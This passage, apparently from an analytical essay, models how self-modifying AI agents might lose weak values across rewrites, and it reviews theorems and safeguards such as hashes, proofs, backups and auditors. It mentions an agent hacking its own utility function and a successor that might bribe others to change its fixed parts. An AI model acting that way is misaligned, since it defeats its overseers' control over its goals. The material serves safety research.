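How much survives until then depends on how fast checking power grows. Suppose it starts at k = 1 and doubles with each rewrite, with S = 10⁹ and q = 0.01 as before. A value with a weight of a millionth has a remaining risk of 0.001 at the first rewrite, 0.0005 at the second and 0.00025 at the third. The risks over all rewrites sum to 0.002, half of which comes from the first, so the value survives indefinitely with a probability of about 99.8 percent.

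A value with a weight of a billionth is not checked until k passes 100, at the eighth rewrite. After seven unchecked rewrites it has a 93 percent chance of survival, and all the later rewrites together reduce this only to about 92 percent. Even a value with a weight of a trillionth, which goes unchecked for 17 rewrites, has an 83 percent chance of lasting forever. An agent that learns this quickly would probably keep nearly all of its weak values.

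If the agent learns more slowly, so that k grows by 1 percent per rewrite instead of doubling, the value with a weight of a millionth has about a 90 percent chance of surviving, or somewhat less if the agent plans ahead. The value with a weight of a billionth now goes unchecked 463 times, and its chance of surviving is about a third of 1 percent.

Checking power might even fall, because each version may be more complicated than the last and harder to examine. If k halves with each rewrite, the agent stops checking the value with a weight of a millionth at the fifth rewrite, and the value with a weight near 1 at the twenty-fifth. Nobody has measured whether k would rise or fall in an advanced AI. Either way, the early rewrites are dangerous for weak values, and human developers are most likely to be involved in those rewrites.

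### Gradual drift

So far we have assumed that a rewrite either keeps a value whole or destroys it. A rewrite could also change a value's weight slightly, and small random changes can accumulate into *drift*. Unlike an outright loss, drift can raise or lower the weight, and later drift can undo it.

Suppose that each rewrite adds a random amount to the weight, following a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Independent changes partly cancel, so after n rewrites the total change has a standard deviation of σ√n. The chance that the weight has changed sign by then is

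Φ(−w/(σ√n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. A negative weight means that an agent which used to want the birds to survive now prefers them gone.

If σ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 100, then σ√n is 10⁻⁵. A weight of 0.001 is then 100 standard deviations from zero and has almost no chance of having changed sign. A weight of 10⁻⁵ has a 16 percent chance of having changed sign, and a weight of 10⁻⁶ has a 46 percent chance. The number of rewrites a weight can withstand grows with the square of the weight, so a value with ten times the weight can withstand a hundred times as many rewrites.

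An agent that compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss the cumulative shift. Each comparison would show a shift of about a millionth, even as the total grew to ten times that.

The same drift can also make a weak value stronger. The weight of 10⁻⁶ is just as likely to have more than doubled as to have changed sign, and after 100 rewrites its typical size, positive or negative, is around 10⁻⁵. Additive noise can also create new values, so an AI with no concern for humans could drift into a slight concern for them or a slight wish to harm them.

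Weak values are safer if the noise is proportional to the weight. Each rewrite then multiplies the weight by a random positive factor, so the sign never changes. If a typical factor raises or lowers the weight by about 10 percent, after 100 rewrites the weight is usually within a factor of 2.7 of its starting weight, whether that was 0.9 or a billionth.

A weight can still become too small to matter. In the earlier example, an AI spares humans only if its weight on their survival exceeds a billionth. With proportional noise of 10 percent, a weight that starts at a millionth has almost no chance of being below a billionth after 100 rewrites, but about a 24 percent chance after 10,000.

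The kind of noise depends partly on how the agent stores its values. A fixed-point number format has equally spaced steps, so rounding errors are about the same size for every weight, and a weight much smaller than one step rounds to zero. In a floating-point format, the steps shrink with the number, so the errors are roughly proportional to the weight. Neither pattern necessarily fits a neural network, where retraining could disturb a value in ways that have little to do with how strongly it is held.

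### Selection among competing AIs

Weak values could also disappear without any errors, if AIs that hold them lose out to AIs that don't. Eli Tyre made this argument in an online debate about whether AIs would be slightly kind to humans. He expects that many AI systems will build further AI systems, and that some will care more about humans than others. Those better at gaining resources and at building successors like themselves will become more common. Caring about humans probably doesn't help with either, so he thinks competition is especially likely to wear away tiny amounts of it.

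In his view, an AI's slight concern for humans will save them only if some of the early AIs have it and AIs learn to coordinate well enough to end the competition before many generations have passed. He would be moderately surprised if superintelligent AIs never managed to coordinate, but he worries that they may not do so in time.

Greenblatt replied that competition favors whatever preserves long-run power, and that an AI with a slight concern for humans can pursue power as well as any other. He allowed an exception for a race so extreme that keeping humans alive took a lot of resources, for instance because industry was boiling the oceans and people needed huge shelters. Tyre agreed that patience and foresight can substitute for competitive values. But he expects the earliest AIs to be about as shortsighted and inconsistent as humans, so he thinks selection would act mostly on values at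 first and on strategic skill later.

Some arithmetic supports Greenblatt for AIs that choose rationally. An AI that gives humans a weight of a millionth will devote at most about a millionth of its resources to them. If this slows its growth by a millionth per generation, its share relative to an otherwise identical rival halves only after about 693,000 generations. An unchecked 1 percent risk of accidental loss per generation would halve it in about 69 generations. A weaker value can slow an AI less, so this kind of selection removes it more slowly, even though it is more likely to be lost by accident.

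Checking that a value has survived a rewrite could handicap an AI more than the value itself does. If checking at every rewrite that it still cares about humans slows a lineage of AIs' growth by 1 percent, the lineage falls behind a careless rival as fast as an unchecked error would destroy that concern. Competition then favors lineages that skip the check, even if they care about humans just as much.

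Even perfect checks that took no effort would not stop a lineage without the value from outgrowing one that has it. But they would make such lineages arise less often, because each accidental loss starts a new one, and selection can only act on differences between lineages. Biologists study the same combination of copying errors and weak selection in genes.

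## Proved results on agents that choose imperfectly

In the models above, the agent balances every risk exactly. Real agents will misjudge some risks, and a few published theorems bear on how much those errors matter.

### Agents that choose perfectly

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's informal argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent takes an action, perceives something and gains a utility between 0 and 1. It discounts later utility by a factor γ per step, so if γ is 0.99, utility 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same utility now.

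One part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the *policy*, the complete rule for choosing actions, that the agent will use at the next step. In a second version of the model, the agent instead selects its next utility function, which determines its policy. The agent can make any change at any time. Real agents have less freedom, but any guarantee that holds for an agent with unlimited power to modify itself also holds for one with less.

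Whether the agent keeps its goals depends on how it predicts and scores the future. In one of the paper's examples, a chess-playing agent scores each future by whatever utility function it will have by then. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It deliberately gives up its original goal by making the change, because it will then rate every position as perfect.

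An agent can also lose its goals by accident. Suppose it uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its current policy will keep making all its decisions. Changes to itself then have no effect on its predictions, so it is indifferent between keeping a good policy and adopting a terrible one. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent unaware of self-modification may accidentally damage itself, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its computer.

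Their main result, Theorem 16, concerns an agent that foresees how each change will affect its later actions and judges the outcome by its current utility function. If its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts does exactly as well, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have done in the same situation. To prove this step by step, suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor that would do worse than the original policy after some perception. The agent gives every possible perception a nonzero probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected utility than the original policy. The agent could keep the original policy, so it rejects the successor.

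The proof covers even the weakest values, as expected for an agent that can check its successors perfectly and without using any resources. But the theorem protects only what the agent achieves, not the values themselves, and it covers only the situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A successor could therefore lack any concern for birds if that concern would never have changed an action in those situations.

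The model also assumes that the agent always gets the successor it selects, without copying errors, and knows what that successor will do. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to study agents that must learn the effects of their self-modifications.

### Agents that fall slightly short

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but dropped the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. An *ε-optimizer* is an agent whose choices fall short of the best available by at most ε in expected discounted utility. The shortfall can have any cause, including a failure to notice that a successor lacks one of the agent's values.

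Their Theorem 7 assumes that the agent meets this standard at the very start, before it has done anything. At step t, compare the policy then in charge with the first policy, put back in charge in the same situation. On average, the later policy does worse by at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

In the proof, the later policy loses δ from step t onward, which is a loss of only γ^(t−1)·δ when discounted to the first step. The agent's total shortfall at the first step is at most ε, so γ^(t−1)·δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The other term, 1/(1−γ), is the most the agent can lose, because a utility of 1 at every step has that discounted total.

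The permitted loss therefore grows exponentially. If ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the most that an agent can have is 100. At the first step it may lose 0.001, which is one part in 100,000 of that maximum. At step 460 it may lose 0.1, and by about step 1,150 it may lose all 100.

The paper includes an example that nearly reaches the bound. The agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and each policy in a long series hands over to the next. With the numbers above, the agent could take the good action for 1,146 steps and the worthless one forever after, and its first policy would still be within 0.001 of optimal.

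The bound holds only on average, so an agent can also concentrate its loss on a rare event. Suppose the agent's first perception has a one in 100,000 chance of being a certain signal. The agent could adopt a successor that gets no utility after that signal and acts perfectly otherwise. It would lose 99 of its 100 units of utility in the rare case and still be within its tolerance. If ε is zero, the theorem reduces to that of Everitt and colleagues, except that the equality holds with probability 1 rather than in every case, so it can fail only after perceptions that the agent considers impossible.

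Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but are slightly wrong about the correct utility function, the world or the right discount factor. These agents lose some utility, but the limit on their loss does not grow with time. Such an agent chooses perfectly by its own mistaken standard, so it never adopts a successor that is worse by that standard.

The loss can still be large from the start. With γ = 0.99, a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.001 at each step can make the agent lose up to 0.2 out of 100, and beliefs that are wrong by 0.001 can make it lose about 18. An error of 0.001 in the utility function can also leave out the wetland birds, since they contribute at most 0.001 per step. An agent with that error has no reason to add the birds later, but it will not go on to lose its commitment to promises.

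### The order in which values may go

Tětek and colleagues treat utility as a single quantity. Their paper does not split it into weighted values, but doing so gives an order in which an ε-optimizer may lose those values.

Suppose that a terminal value of weight w contributes at most w to utility at each step. If the agent loses it from step t onward, the loss comes to at most w/(1−γ) at that time, and counts for γ^(t−1) times as much when seen from the first step. The loss is within the agent's tolerance once

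γ^(t−1)·w/(1−γ) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99 again, this gives:

| What the agent loses | Weight | First step at which the loss is within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| A very weak value | 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| The birds | 0.001 | 460 |
| A value ten times as heavy | 0.01 | 689 |
| The promises | 0.099 | 917 |
| The theorems | 0.9 | 1,137 |
| Everything | 1 | 1,147 |

Multiplying a value's weight by ten protects it for only about 229 more steps. The bound protects values with more weight for longer, but over a long enough run it protects none of them.

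An agent could not lose all three values at the steps listed in the table, because ε has to cover all of its losses together. An agent that loses the birds at step 460 has used up nearly all of its tolerance. An agent that used a third of its tolerance on each value could lose the birds at step 569, the promises at step 1,026 and the theorems at step 1,246.

It is unclear how far this bound supports the argument for selective loss, because it describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly. An agent could use its whole tolerance on a clumsy way of proving theorems and keep all its values.

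The bound is also not specific to weak values. At the first step, it allows the agent to lose all of a value with a weight of 10⁻⁵, or instead one part in 90,000 of what it wanted from theorems. Weak values are more exposed only in that a small tolerance can be enough to lose them entirely. Predicting that they will be lost first requires a further reason to expect errors to affect them, such as the lighter checking in the earlier model.

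Discounting causes the exponential growth. If the discount factor reflects what the agent really wants, then losing everything at step 1,147 matters to it no more than losing 0.001 today, and failing to prevent the loss is hardly a mistake. The growth is a problem if the agent or its designers care about the distant future and discount it only to keep the calculations manageable. Tětek and colleagues think this second case is more likely.

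The paper leaves the case of agents that don't discount to future work. If such an agent has a fixed lifetime and counts every step equally, losing a value lowers the agent's total utility by up to w for each remaining step, so the loss is within tolerance only during the last ε/w steps. That means only the final step for the birds, and no step at all for the promises and the theorems. Weak values are still the first to become expendable, but the permitted loss no longer grows.

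The growth also depends on the agent having to meet the standard only once. If every later version also stayed within ε of the best choice, as judged by the original utility function, the loss could never exceed ε. Only values with weights up to 10⁻⁵ could then vanish completely. But later versions would reliably stay that close only if something preserved and enforced the original utility function. Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody does this, since human operators in their model never correct the agent's goals, knowledge or behavior. They also leave open whether an agent that could reason about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself.

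### Rules that demand evidence of improvement

An agent whose choices aren't fully reliable could follow a strict rule about which changes to its own code to accept. The best-known proposal is Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected future utility. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data, so researchers have looked for rules that need only statistical evidence.

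Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, consider an agent that learns to make predictions from examples and can rewrite the way it learns. They focus mainly on *capacity*, the flexibility of the family of models the agent can choose from. A common measure of capacity is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. An agent that keeps increasing its capacity may fit its past data better and better while losing any guarantee that it will predict new data well. Wang and colleagues prove that learning guarantees valid for every possible source of data survive self-modification if and only if the capacity the agent can reach has a fixed limit.

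Their rule requires a rewrite to reduce the error on a separate set of validation examples by at least 2e + τ, where e is the most a validation score is likely to be off and τ is a chosen margin. The rule doubles e because the scores of both the old and new models may be wrong. The new model must also stay under a capacity cap, K, chosen before anyone looks at the validation examples.

With high probability, every rewrite that passes reduces the true error by at least τ. The final model's error exceeds the lowest error possible under the cap by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(K/m), where m is the number of training examples. In one simulation, an agent following the rule reached a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for an agent that kept adding capacity.

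A rewrite that only destroys a weak value can pass this rule only through a rare statistical error, because it improves nothing. It can also pass if it brings a large enough gain elsewhere. Suppose that a thousandth of the examples concern birds and that the rule requires an improvement of 0.02. A rewrite that gets every bird example wrong adds at most 0.001 to the total error. If its improvement on theorems reduces the total error by 0.03, the net reduction is at least 0.029, and the rewrite passes provided it stays under the cap.

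This is a good trade by the agent's own weights. But a successor with the same gain that cared about birds as much as before would be better, and an agent that sees only the total cannot tell that anything is missing.

Strong values are harder to lose in this way. Suppose the examples match the agent's weights and the old version made no errors on the value in question. A rewrite that ruins the agent's performance on promises must then gain 0.119 elsewhere to pass. One that ruins its performance on theorems must gain 0.92, which is impossible because everything else adds up to 0.1. A rule based on the total score therefore protects values roughly in order of their weight, even though the agent checks them all equally.

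The margin does limit how often this can happen. Each accepted rewrite reduces the error by at least τ, so if τ is 0.01, an agent that starts with an error of 0.3 and can reach 0.1 at best will accept at most 20 rewrites. If each rewrite carried a 1 percent risk of losing a particular value, that value would have an 82 percent chance of surviving all 20.

### Limiting errors over a lifetime

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on fresh data. They allow the first test a small chance of wrongly accepting a change, and each later test a smaller one. If the chance for the k-th test is δ/(k·(k+1)), for example, the chances sum to δ over an endless series of tests, so the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. With δ at 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent and the tenth about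 0.05 percent. In the same way, a value can last forever if the risks at successive rewrites have a finite sum.

The guarantee makes the method miss some improvements. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with at most 512 observations, a test with a 5 percent error allowance accepts an improvement of 0.10 only 29 percent of the time, and a test with the smaller allowance given to the tenth test accepts it less than 5 percent of the time. In simulations of a numerical problem, their method made no false acceptances in 2,000 runs, while a rule with only a brief screening made at least one in 76.5 percent of runs. Their method's final results were slightly better, but it used about nine times as many comparisons.

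Such a rule could also make lost weak values hard to restore, since a small gain in a total score is as hard to detect as a small loss. Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple test implies that about 24 million comparisons would ensure a 90 percent chance of accepting a repair that restored the agent's concern for birds, even with the first test's relatively generous allowance. A better test might need far fewer comparisons.

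The repair is at least possible, because the method does not let the agent change the scoring rule. A rewritten system may neglect birds, but the scoring rule still counts them. Wu and colleagues say that any change to the scoring rule needs a separate justification, so their theorem does not cover an agent that rewrites the standard it uses to judge its successors. Losing a value is most likely to be permanent for an agent of this kind.

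Several groups have since developed rules of this kind for an AI agent's *harness*, the prompts, memory, tools and other software around a fixed language model. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tests each modification against a fixed lifetime error budget, in a system that can also adjust a small add-on to the model. Wu and colleagues note that the safety of the whole combination remains unproved. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a condition for reliably adopting a changed harness and find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how good the agent can become.

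### Rules that tolerate small losses

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, accept some small losses to let more improvements through. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that reduce the average score by ε or more. Here ε is a threshold for a single update, not the lifetime shortfall in the theorem of Tětek and colleagues. In the main experiments, ε was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit on the share was 30 percent.

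With those settings, an update that destroyed only the agent's concern for birds would not count as an error, and neither would one that destroyed only its commitment to promises, which has a weight of 0.099. The guarantee covers only larger losses, so the only one of the agent's three values it covers is the one about theorems.

Small tolerated losses can also add up. Wu and colleagues cite work by Feng, Emerson and Simon on *bio-creep*, the gradual deterioration of medical prediction software when a regulator approves a series of updates that each seem hardly worse than the version before. The TRUST guarantee on final performance allows for this by subtracting up to ε for each harmful update the agent accepts.

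In practice, TRUST did much better than its tolerance would suggest. Gao and colleagues compared it with four other rules on three sets of tasks, using two language models. A greedy rule accepted any update with a higher validation score, and on average 46 percent of the updates it accepted brought no real improvement, compared with 3 percent for TRUST. TRUST also had the largest average gain, at 24.8 percentage points. Of two versions of the method from Wu and colleagues, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all runs.

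The score under TRUST hardly ever fell. Even in the worst of the six settings, the largest drop during a run averaged only 0.27 percentage points. That is a very good result for the total, but losing the birds completely would lower it by only 0.1 points. The experiments measured overall task scores, not whether agents kept particular values, so they don't show how often agents lose a small component while making a larger gain elsewhere.

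*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) raises a related concern. A single update can change several parts of a harness, and judging it as one unit obscures which of the lasting changes matter for safety. An agent would have to examine the parts of an update separately to keep one that improves its proofs and reject another that deletes its records of the wetland.

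## Safeguards that protect strong and weak values alike

An agent can protect its weak values along with its strong ones by copying its whole list of values into a successor and then comparing the two lists character by character. It doesn't decide separately whether to protect a weak value, such as its concern for wetland birds, because the comparison covers the whole list and leaving one value out would save almost no effort. The argument for selective loss doesn't apply to such an agent, since it depends on the assumption that an agent spends effort on protecting each value separately.

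### One check for every value

Suppose that a single check, with effort c, lowers the risk to every value at once to q·exp(−k·c). The expected loss is the sum of w·S·q·exp(−k·c) over all the values. Since the weights sum to 1, this is simply S·q·exp(−k·c), and the agent minimizes

S·q·exp(−k·c) + c.

As before, it adds effort until the saving, k·S·p per unit, falls to 1, which gives

p = 1/(k·S).

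The remaining risk no longer depends on a value's weight. With S = 10⁹ and k = 1, every value has a remaining risk of 10⁻⁹ per rewrite. Under separate checks, a value with a weight of one millionth had a risk of 10⁻³, so the shared check reduces its risk by a factor of a million. Its chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites rises from 37 percent to 99.9999 percent.

The shared check also takes less work. When q is 0.01, the agent that values theorems, promises and birds needs 39 units of effort to check them separately but only 16 to check them together. A shared check can still be the better choice if it is less powerful than the separate checks. For this agent, it needs at least 38 percent of their checking power. For an agent with a thousand equally weighted values, 0.1 percent is enough.

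All this requires a check that detects damage to a weak value as readily as damage to a strong one. Comparing total scores does not work, because losing the birds barely changes the total.

### Exact copies

An agent with a written list of values can come close to an ideal shared check. It can compute a short fingerprint of each copy of the list, such as a 256-bit number, and compare the fingerprints. A random change to the list has only about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving the fingerprint the same, whether it affects the entry for birds or the entry for theorems.

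Storage errors are manageable too. In an online discussion of how long an AI could preserve its goals, one participant estimated that stored data fail at a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. Suppose the list takes up a million bits, and the agent keeps three copies and corrects them daily by majority vote. An error gets through only if the same bit fails in two copies on the same day. If failures are independent, the chance of any such error in a billion years is about 1 in 4,000.

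But an exact copy preserves only the text of a goal, and a new system may interpret that text differently. Suppose one item on the list is to protect concept number 4,127, which means wetland birds in the agent's current model of the world. If a rewrite reorganizes the model, number 4,127 might come to mean boats, and the fingerprints would still match. Similarly, the software that failed in the Ariane 5 disaster had worked correctly on Ariane 4.

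In *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) recommends that whoever changes a structure that a value depends on also supply a map from the old structure to the new one. Database engineers already take this precaution. A program can easily confirm that the map has an entry for every concept on the list, so this is another shared check. Confirming that each entry is correct may take separate work for each concept, which would again give the agent a reason to put more effort into its strong values.

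Even so, weak values are safer than before. Suppose that copying and mapping reduce the unchecked risk from 0.01 to 10⁻⁵ for every value, and that the agent can find the remaining errors only by separate checks. With S = 10⁹ and k = 1, it now makes no separate check on values with a weight below 10⁻⁴. A value with a weight of 10⁻⁶ therefore has a risk of 10⁻⁵. That is much higher than the risk of 10⁻⁹ or so for theorems, but a hundred times lower than it would be with separate checks alone.

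Values that a neural network has learned are harder to protect by copying. Training adjusts a huge number of parameters, and no separate file lists the resulting values. The agent can copy all the parameters exactly, but then it hasn't improved anything. If it retrains the network, many parameters will change, and comparing the two versions won't reveal whether any of the changes matter to the birds. Testing the new network against a written list of values would help only with those the agent knows it has.

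### Proof

A proof can cover how a system will interpret its goals as well as the text of those goals. Yudkowsky uses computer chips to illustrate how reliable such proofs can be. The makers of a chip with 155 million transistors can't patch it after they sell it, so engineers guide a computer to a formal proof that the design is correct, and the computer verifies each step. A proof of ten billion steps is then as reliable as a proof of ten. A human reader would probably miss an error somewhere in the ten billion, but the computer checks every step equally thoroughly, including any that concern only a minor goal.

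Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, argued that statistical tests are unsuitable for self-modifications that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to how an AI's code represents or interprets its goals. For certain kinds of self-modification, at some stages of an AI's development, they suggested something like mathematical proof, which avoids a separate risk at each rewrite.

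One critic objected that statistics can also give strong guarantees, such as a probability of failure of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky answered that testing a generic program to that standard would take about 10¹⁰⁰ trials, and that even then the guarantee would hold only if the trials exactly matched the conditions the program would meet in the real world. The critic replied, correctly, that far fewer samples can show with that much confidence that two averages differ by at most 0.01. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the measured averages are equal, about 4.6 million paired trials are enough. But a successor that no longer values the birds scores only 0.001 lower on average, so it could easily satisfy such a guarantee.

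A proof can have the same gap if it shows only that a successor will attain more total value. A successor that is 1 percent better at proving theorems but has no concern for birds gains 0.009 and loses 0.001, so the proof would be valid despite the lost value. The Gödel machine described earlier requires only this kind of proof. To protect its concern for birds, the agent would have to prove that the successor has the same utility function, or that it will do no worse on any single value.

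An agent also faces a logical difficulty in trusting a successor that acts only on what it can prove safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent must assume that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent is assuming that its own proofs are always right. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*. They found technical ways around it for some deterministic settings, but had only a very crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities.

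Later work has made some progress with such agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. It also sketches basic results on when agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time.

In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) thinks researchers paid the Löbian obstacle too much attention, because proofs can fail in more ordinary ways. The formal description may not match reality, the people or AIs running the verification may make mistakes, or the proof-checking software may have a bug. A faulty proof checker endangers all values equally, but an incomplete formal description probably endangers weak values more, since its writers are less likely to notice that a minor concern is missing.

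### What a proof costs

The best records of how much work a large proof takes come from *seL4*, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that fully controls the hardware, so a single bug in it can damage any part of the system. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code when the team first completed its proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code it covered.

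Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that developing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. Of the proof effort, 9 person-years went into general tools and 11 into proofs specific to seL4. They expected that a team could repeat the proof for a new kernel in about 6 person-years.

Testing and use in student projects had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and this verification revealed another 144, many of them simple typing mistakes. Tests of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with a correctness proof, also support the use of proofs. Researchers quoted in seL4's documentation used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, and found none of the errors in its middle stages that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

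A self-modifying agent would have to update its proof after every rewrite, and the seL4 team's experience suggests that the effort this takes varies greatly. Small optimizations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. One larger set of features took several person-months to design and build, and between 1.5 and 2 person-years to verify. Klein and colleagues describe fundamental changes to existing features as "bad news", because they can invalidate much of what the team has already proved. The effort therefore depends mainly on how much of the system a change affects. A proof that covers the whole utility function takes the same work whether the error it prevents would have destroyed a strong value or a weak one.

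The first proof also reduced the work needed for later ones. Once the team had shown that the code matched its specification, it could prove further properties from the specification, which was much simpler. Proving that the kernel prevents unauthorized changes to data took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what Klein and colleagues estimate for a proof made directly from the code. An agent might likewise prove its general design correct to protect its strong values, then add a theorem about the birds with much less effort.

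Suppose one unit of checking is an hour of work, a person-year has 2,000 hours, and S = 10⁹ and q = 0.01 as before. Without any checking, the agent expects to lose 10 million hours' worth of value at each rewrite, so a proof that takes 41,000 hours is clearly worthwhile. If each additional theorem about a single value takes 1,200 hours and removes the whole risk to that value, it is worthwhile for weights above about 0.00012. This justifies a theorem for the birds, but not for a value with a weight of a millionth.

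These figures are for human labor, and an AI that could write its own proofs might need far less of it. The harder problem is deciding what to prove. The seL4 team had a precise specification and designed the kernel to be easy to verify, but nobody has a comparable specification of what it means for a neural network to care about birds.

One side in the debate about proofs pointed out that an AI chooses its own modifications, so it could restrict itself to changes that are easy to verify. It would miss some improvements, and a value with a weight of a millionth would rarely justify that loss. But if the AI adopts the restriction to protect its theorems and promises, the weaker value may become safer too.

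### Backups and restoration

An agent can also keep a backup of its values so that it can restore any it loses. But a successor that has lost its concern for birds has no motive to use the backup. It would even slightly prefer not to, because restoring that concern would divert some of its resources to the wetland.

The original agent can provide a motive in advance by giving its successors a standing commitment to the original list of values, strong enough to override such objections. A rewrite might destroy this commitment too, but because it protects every value, the agent has reason to guard it as carefully as its strongest value. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of destroying an unchecked value, and restoration independently fails once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of permanently losing that value is then 10⁻⁵ per rewrite, regardless of its weight.

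A successor system can restore a lost value only if it notices the loss. If it compared itself with the original system instead of the previous version, it would also detect slow drift.

Alternatively, an older version could keep running and audit its successor. Bukatin suggests keeping some instances from older generations running unchanged indefinitely, for the sake of diversity and conservation. An older version still cares about the birds, so it has the motive that the successor lacks. But it gives them a weight of only 0.001, so unless it can compare everything at once, it will examine the successor's concern for theorems and promises more closely than its concern for the birds. Its main advantage is that it can keep looking for errors long after the rewrite.

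Suppose a value has a 1 percent risk of being lost at each rewrite, and an auditor checks for it after every ten rewrites and always restores it if it is missing. The value will then be missing from about 5 percent of versions. If the auditor checks only after every hundred rewrites, the value will be missing from about 37 percent. An occasional gap is harmless for some values, but if one version lacks concern for a bird species and lets it die out, restoring the concern later will not bring the species back.

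The auditor must also be able to understand its successors and make them accept a repair. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that guardian AIs would work as a safeguard for systems at or above human level. He argues that having several parties watch one another guarantees nothing unless they have suitable motives. An unchanged older version has suitable motives, but it may be less capable than the system it audits.

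He is also skeptical of making part of an AI unchangeable, since the changeable parts can often get around the fixed ones, and the AI may persuade or bribe others to alter them. An agent that wants to keep its values has no reason to bribe anyone, but a successor that has lost one of those values might. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposed an AI with a fixed goal and changeable beliefs, but noted that the goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs, so its meaning can shift as those beliefs change, even if nobody edits the goal.

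### Waiting for better checks

An agent that cannot yet check a rewrite well can postpone it. Like a shared check, the delay protects all the agent's values. If waiting would lower the risk of losing each value from p₁ to p₂, the agent expects to save a fraction p₁ − p₂ of all attainable value, and it should wait if the delay loses less than that.

Suppose that waiting would lower the risk from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. If the only penalty for waiting is the expansion of space, the agent could justify a wait of up to about 5,000 years by Ord's figure. In the race described earlier, where each week of delay carries a one-in-a-million risk, it could justify only about a week.

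The agent would not wait as long if only a weak value were in danger. In the race, it would wait about ten minutes to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk to a value with a weight of one millionth. All these limits overstate how long the agent would wait, because it also loses whatever the rewrite would have contributed in the meantime.

For postponement to help, the agent must also be able to improve its checking without the rewrite it is postponing. It could develop separate verification tools or get help from others, but if building a better check requires a more intelligent version of the agent, waiting would achieve nothing.

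### Goals about goals, and values that grow back

Instead of fixed parts and guardians, Goertzel proposes giving an AI *metagoals*, which are goals about how its other goals may change. A metagoal of *goal stability* keeps the main goals roughly constant, and one of *moderated goal evolution* lets them change slowly. His mathematics relies partly on the contraction mapping theorem, by which repeated steps lead to the same end point from any starting point if every step reduces the distance between any two points by at least a fixed proportion. He only sketches his proofs and calls the treatment semi-formal.

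If the end point includes a concern for birds, a metagoal of this kind could restore that concern after an accident, much as a standing commitment to the original list would. How well it works depends on how the agent measures distance between sets of goals. Suppose distance is the share of attainable value on which two sets of goals disagree, each step reduces the distance from the end point by 10 percent, and each rewrite adds an error of up to 0.0005. The distance then eventually stays below about 0.005, which is good for the agent's goals as a whole. But losing the concern for birds adds only 0.001, so that concern could stay missing indefinitely. A measure that counted each value equally would protect it better, but in Goertzel's most flexible version, the measure can itself change over time.

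In the 2026 essay, Goertzel proposes that a system should hold its values in many places. In many AI systems, deleting the sentence that states a goal would erase the goal. A person's honesty would survive a similar loss, he argues, because it also exists in habits, memories and relationships, which could restore the lost part. He says that a system *possesses* a goal if its ordinary processes would rebuild the goal after such damage and restore its control over behavior.

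According to Goertzel, a system needs both this kind of repair and checks on deliberate changes to protect its values. Without repair, ordinary wear gradually destroys values even if the system vets every deliberate change perfectly. A single unvetted change that is too large can also destroy a value along with everything it could regrow from. With both safeguards in place, total drift stays below a fixed limit, however many changes follow, as long as repair between changes undoes more damage than the next change causes. Otherwise, the system can lose a value entirely through a series of steps that each look harmless.

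An agent that rarely acts on a weak value, such as a concern for birds, may have few memories and habits from which that value could regrow after a rewrite. Suppose each rewrite has a 50 percent chance of erasing each memory, independently of the others, and a value can regrow from any memory that survives. A value with 100 supporting memories will almost certainly survive a rewrite, but one with three has a 12.5 percent chance of being lost.

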